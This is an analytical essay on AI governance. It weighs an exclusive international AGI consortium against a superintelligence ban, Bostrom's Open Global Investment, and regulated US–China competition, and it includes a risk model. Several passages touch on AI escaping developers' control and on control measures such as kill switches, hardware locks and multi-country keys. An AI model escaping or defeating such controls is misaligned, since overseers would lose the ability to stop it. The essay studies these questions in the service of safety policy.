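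Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that such a coalition lacks both verification and legitimacy. It can monitor compliance well only in friendly countries, and it expects states that had no part in writing the rules to obey them. Control of the chip supply would partly solve the verification problem, because the coalition would know roughly how many chips it had sold to each country, but it would not know how those chips were being used unless the country admitted inspectors. The lack of legitimacy is a practical problem as well as a moral one, since a government that regards the rules as a foreign monopoly will have fewer scruples about smuggling.

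Leaving smaller states out would not be safe for long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next-closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. The coalition therefore needs both countries as members and some power over everyone else. It also has to watch its own members, who might secretly move forbidden research to a country outside the agreement.

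### Whether a joint project "brings back" enforcement

Most designers of exclusive projects, including Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought, did not hope to do without enforcement, though saying that a joint project "brings back" enforcement implies that they did. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, likewise begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and leaves international institutions to its next phase.

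The fifth premise therefore does not fairly describe these proposals, but it does apply to the looser hope, which OpenAI's founders encouraged, that governments can choose a joint project instead of a rule. A government that joined a project to avoid policing its rivals would still have to police them. It would also need protection against a partner seizing the shared AGI, a risk that states would not face if they had merely agreed not to train large models.

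## Whether an enforceable ban makes the consortium unnecessary

If governments can stop every large training run outside the consortium, they can also stop the consortium's own runs. Supporters of an exclusive project must therefore explain why the consortium should build a system they consider too dangerous for anyone else to build.

### The case against an exemption

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the possible ways to avoid a race, but they think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until people have dealt with its catastrophic risks. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align such a system with human values. A consortium without rivals could test its models for as long as it liked, but it would still have to develop tests that work.

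Many experts reportedly put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about AI in general, so a patient consortium might run a lower risk.

The compute threshold makes it awkward to defend an exemption for the consortium. If models slightly above the limit are safe, other states will want to train them too, for medicine, science or defence. If they may be dangerous, the same risk exists in the consortium's data centre, because joint ownership by governments does not make a model less able to escape its developers' control.

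A defender of the consortium can answer that nobody knows where the danger begins, so a cautious developer could scale up in small steps. A consortium could train with far more compute than MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding what companies have already used. This margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the historical rate, in under six years a run at the limit will produce a model as capable as Grok 4. Forethought's consortium could not stay within the margin anyway, since its purpose is to build AGI.

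Exempting the consortium may also invite suspicion and imitation. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, as MIRI summarises it, forbids both signatories and anyone in their jurisdiction to develop superintelligence. Under an exclusive project, by contrast, outsiders would see the consortium train the kind of model they had given up, and would have to trust its members not to pass the results to their armed forces.

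The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful test of this worry because it also has exemptions. Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes part of the bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while trying to stop everyone else from getting them. The treaty has been in force since 1970 and most countries have kept to it, so an unequal ban can last. But India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs. The world has survived those failures but might not survive one that produced an uncontrolled superintelligence.

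### Calls for a ban in 2026

Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal in 2023. By June 2026, Miotti was calling an international prohibition the "only solution" in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay for the magazine *Persuasion* that does not propose a joint project. Under the essay's plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and seek an agreement abroad, and the signatories would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it.

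Miotti repeated the demand in a September *TIME* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded and runs, asks for the same thing.

Miotti's reasoning has changed considerably since the MAGIC proposal. Miotti now argues that no technical solution is in sight and that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing superintelligence. That would rule out a jointly owned superintelligence as firmly as a private one. Miotti may still support MAGIC, however. The essay is short, so its omission of MAGIC doesn't prove otherwise, and a ban on superintelligence would leave a consortium free to build weaker systems.

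Legislators in the United States and Britain have also taken up the idea of a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to Senator Sanders's bill because it would outlaw current systems, which the sponsors themselves describe as having the forbidden traits. An exclusive project would face the same argument about definitions, since it also has to tell outsiders what they may not build.

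### Useful AI without AGI

People give up less under a ban if they can get most of the benefits of AI without the forbidden kind. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three. Developers could still build what Aguirre calls Tool AI. A program that excels at designing drugs but does nothing else would qualify, and so might a general assistant that works only under close human supervision.

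Aguirre would cap the computation used to train and run models, so that no system becomes too powerful or operates too fast. Developers who combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm caused, even if they had not been careless. The law would protect developers from this liability if they kept to limited, controllable systems.

If Tool AI can deliver medicines and economic growth, a consortium has a much weaker claim to be the only safe source of them. But the boundary between Tool AI and more autonomous systems is hard to enforce, because a general model becomes more autonomous when its owner gives it a longer task and checks on it less often, and inspectors who count chips can't detect that change.

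Neither Aguirre nor Scher and colleagues want a permanent ban. Aguirre would leave any later decision to build more powerful systems to "humanity as a whole". Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and controls on misuse are strong. Another possible condition is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project". Scher and colleagues' plan may therefore end with something like a consortium, after the safety problem is solved, whereas MAGIC would start work before then.

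### Power in the hands of one developer

A safe AGI would still give its owner enormous power. In the past, a government that wanted to spy on its citizens or crush its opponents needed thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so make coups easier. Under an exclusive project, a state that the AGI developer mistreats would also have no other developer to turn to.

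The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for relying on joint ownership to prevent abuse by any single member. Bostrom points out that it was a collaboration between the United States, Britain and, to a lesser extent, Canada. In agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill committed their countries to full cooperation after the war unless both agreed to end it. In 1946, after the bomb had been built, Congress passed the McMahon Act and cut the allies off. Britain then had to recreate the technology itself, at great expense.

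Those agreements were not treaties ratified by the Senate. Ratification would have given Britain a firmer promise, but Bostrom notes that American courts follow a later act of Congress even when it conflicts with a ratified treaty. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are meant to protect the allies physically where legal protections might fail.

A ban concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that gathers AI chips into monitored sites and tracks researchers. They consider the present course much worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. The risk from a consortium is closer to that of a ban, because many governments would share control of it. But whoever captured the consortium's AGI could close laboratories and harass scientists, as a ban's inspectors could, and do much more besides.

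### What a consortium could add to a ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb, which Scher describes as a sort of compensation. The treaty is reasonable evidence that states want something in return for abstaining, but not that they need a share in the forbidden technology. Scher and colleagues would offer these states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no compensation is necessary, because a government that understood the danger would want to join out of fear. Its example is North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and the danger of superintelligence lies in building it.

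The 1946 claim that inspectors must also be developers was never tested, because the Atomic Development Authority was never created. The claim is plausible for AI while methods change quickly. A ban that also restricts research would make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs, and anything not on the list would suggest forbidden research. Inspectors would need to understand the known methods well, which they could learn by training permitted models.

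**Lawful work for researchers.** Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Some might work in secret if a ban ended their careers. A consortium could employ many of them, but so could a safety institute or a company making Tool AI. Paying 10,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about the price of the chips for one 90-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments could afford that without training a frontier model, although money might not satisfy people who want to build AGI.

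A consortium could improve safety research by studying models stronger than any that exist today and perhaps using them to automate alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt the automation would work, because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones are more dangerous to create. In either case, the AI would already have to be trustworthy, or people would need a way to get honest work out of an untrustworthy one. Still, some failures may appear only in stronger models, and researchers under a strict ban could not examine them.

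A consortium might help a ban last longer, because governments might tolerate limits for longer if they saw a supervised project making progress, though there is no direct evidence for this. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think five years might not be enough. They admit that leaders may come to fear a secret project elsewhere and consider leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Their proposal keeps chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, but a large state could use those chips to restart quickly. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them.

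A consortium could also cause the ban to break down sooner. Its members would hold a more capable model every year, so a member that broke away would start further ahead than a state that broke a complete halt, and the temptation to leave would grow as the models improved.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's proposal, Open Global Investment (OGI), would not create a new international project. Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders out. Bostrom describes OGI as close to the status quo.

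The model has two versions. In one, the government licenses a single company and obstructs its competitors, so this version needs a ban as much as any consortium does. In the other, several companies compete and none has a monopoly. Bostrom doesn't choose between them, but agrees that a "CERN for AGI" could secure a global monopoly only if all capable states made a binding agreement to stop their own projects. Bostrom adds that if states were ever willing to sign such an agreement, they might also accept one that secured a company's monopoly.

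OGI's main advantage is feasibility. It could begin under existing company law, without a treaty or huge public spending, and the companies would have less reason to resist it than a government takeover. The American constitution would protect foreign shareholders by requiring compensation if the government took their property. Bostrom suggests limiting any one country's holding to a figure such as 20 per cent. At that limit China would receive about twenty times the share of profits that Forethought's plan would give it for staying in good standing, though it would have to buy the shares.

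Voting power might be harder to get. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while two other classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes and might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The United States has also frozen foreign assets during security crises, which is when a Chinese shareholder would most need its rights.

As a further safeguard, several countries could hold keys that keep the data centres running, much like the hardware locks that Scher and colleagues mention. Suppose each of nine countries regularly sends a signed message, and the machines stop if fewer than four messages arrive. At least six countries would then have to withhold their messages to halt the machines.

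Companies would still compete, and Bostrom acknowledges that this would limit pauses for safety work. Regulation could slow all the American companies together, but not a Chinese one. Foreign investment might make rival governments a little less eager to race, but Bostrom says it is certainly not enough at present to make them abandon their own projects. A government that thinks a six-month lead is too short for safe development would have the same short lead under OGI.

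One commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that OGI would give a huge windfall to founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. Another critic wants AGI stopped, and Bostrom concedes that OGI "would presumably not be the way to go" for people with that aim.

### Rivals under common rules

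States could keep several developers and still restrain the race between them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal under which the two countries regulate frontier AI together. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would reach similar capability and no project would have an overwhelming lead. Frontier training centres would publish their methods, so a company could check whether its competitors were cutting corners.

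To discourage cheating, each side could have the means to destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down. It might hold kill switches, or the data centres could be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the threat of destroying data centres would work. If the United States broke the deal, China could start a round of destruction in which both countries lost their data centres, or it could keep its own and race. China might well choose to race, because destruction would certainly do enormous economic damage and the United States could first copy its weights and algorithms somewhere safe. This is less of a problem under a complete halt, because a state that broke it would have no newly trained frontier model to take with it.

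### When each option is better

A rough calculation shows how the choice between a ban alone and a ban with a consortium depends on safety and duration. Suppose a ban by itself has a chance *b* of collapsing before people learn to build AI safely, and the race that follows ends in disaster with probability *r*. The total risk is *br*. With a consortium, the chance of collapse becomes *c* and the danger of the later race becomes *s*, but the consortium's own work may cause a disaster first, with probability *q*. The total is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*cs*, so the consortium reduces the risk only if

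*q* < (*br* − *cs*)/(1 − *cs*).

The table uses 60 per cent for *b* and 50 per cent for *r*, so the ban alone carries a 30 per cent risk. A 60 per cent chance of collapse over 20 years corresponds to about 4.5 per cent a year, and a 40 per cent chance to about 2.5 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Effect of the consortium | Chance of collapse (*c*) | Danger of the later race (*s*) | Most risk its own work may add (*q*) |
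|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| The ban lasts longer | 40% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Safety methods improve | 60% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 16.7% |
| The ban becomes more fragile | 70% | 50% | Worse even at 0% |

If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can yet build such systems safely, *q* is high for any consortium that aims at AGI, and the ban alone is better. A consortium that stayed near the level of existing models would have a much lower *q* and might still improve safety research. The case for building further is strongest if a complete halt would soon collapse, because a five-year pause achieves little if racing then resumes with no new safety methods.

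States would also disagree about *q*, because it includes the chance that somebody seizes the project. Suppose Canada and China both put the risk of an accident at 5 per cent, but Canada puts the risk of an American seizure at 2 per cent and China puts it at 20. Their estimates of *q* are then about 7 and 24 per cent. If the consortium made the ban last longer but changed nothing else, Canada should accept it and China should prefer a ban with no exemption. China's opinion matters more, because a ban can survive without Canada's chips but would fail if China used its own to defy it.

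Regulated competition is the better choice when Washington and Beijing will accept neither a halt nor a common project. OGI then offers wider ownership and some public control while requiring little diplomacy. Plan A would do more to slow the race, but it needs an agreement between the two governments and inspections that both trust.
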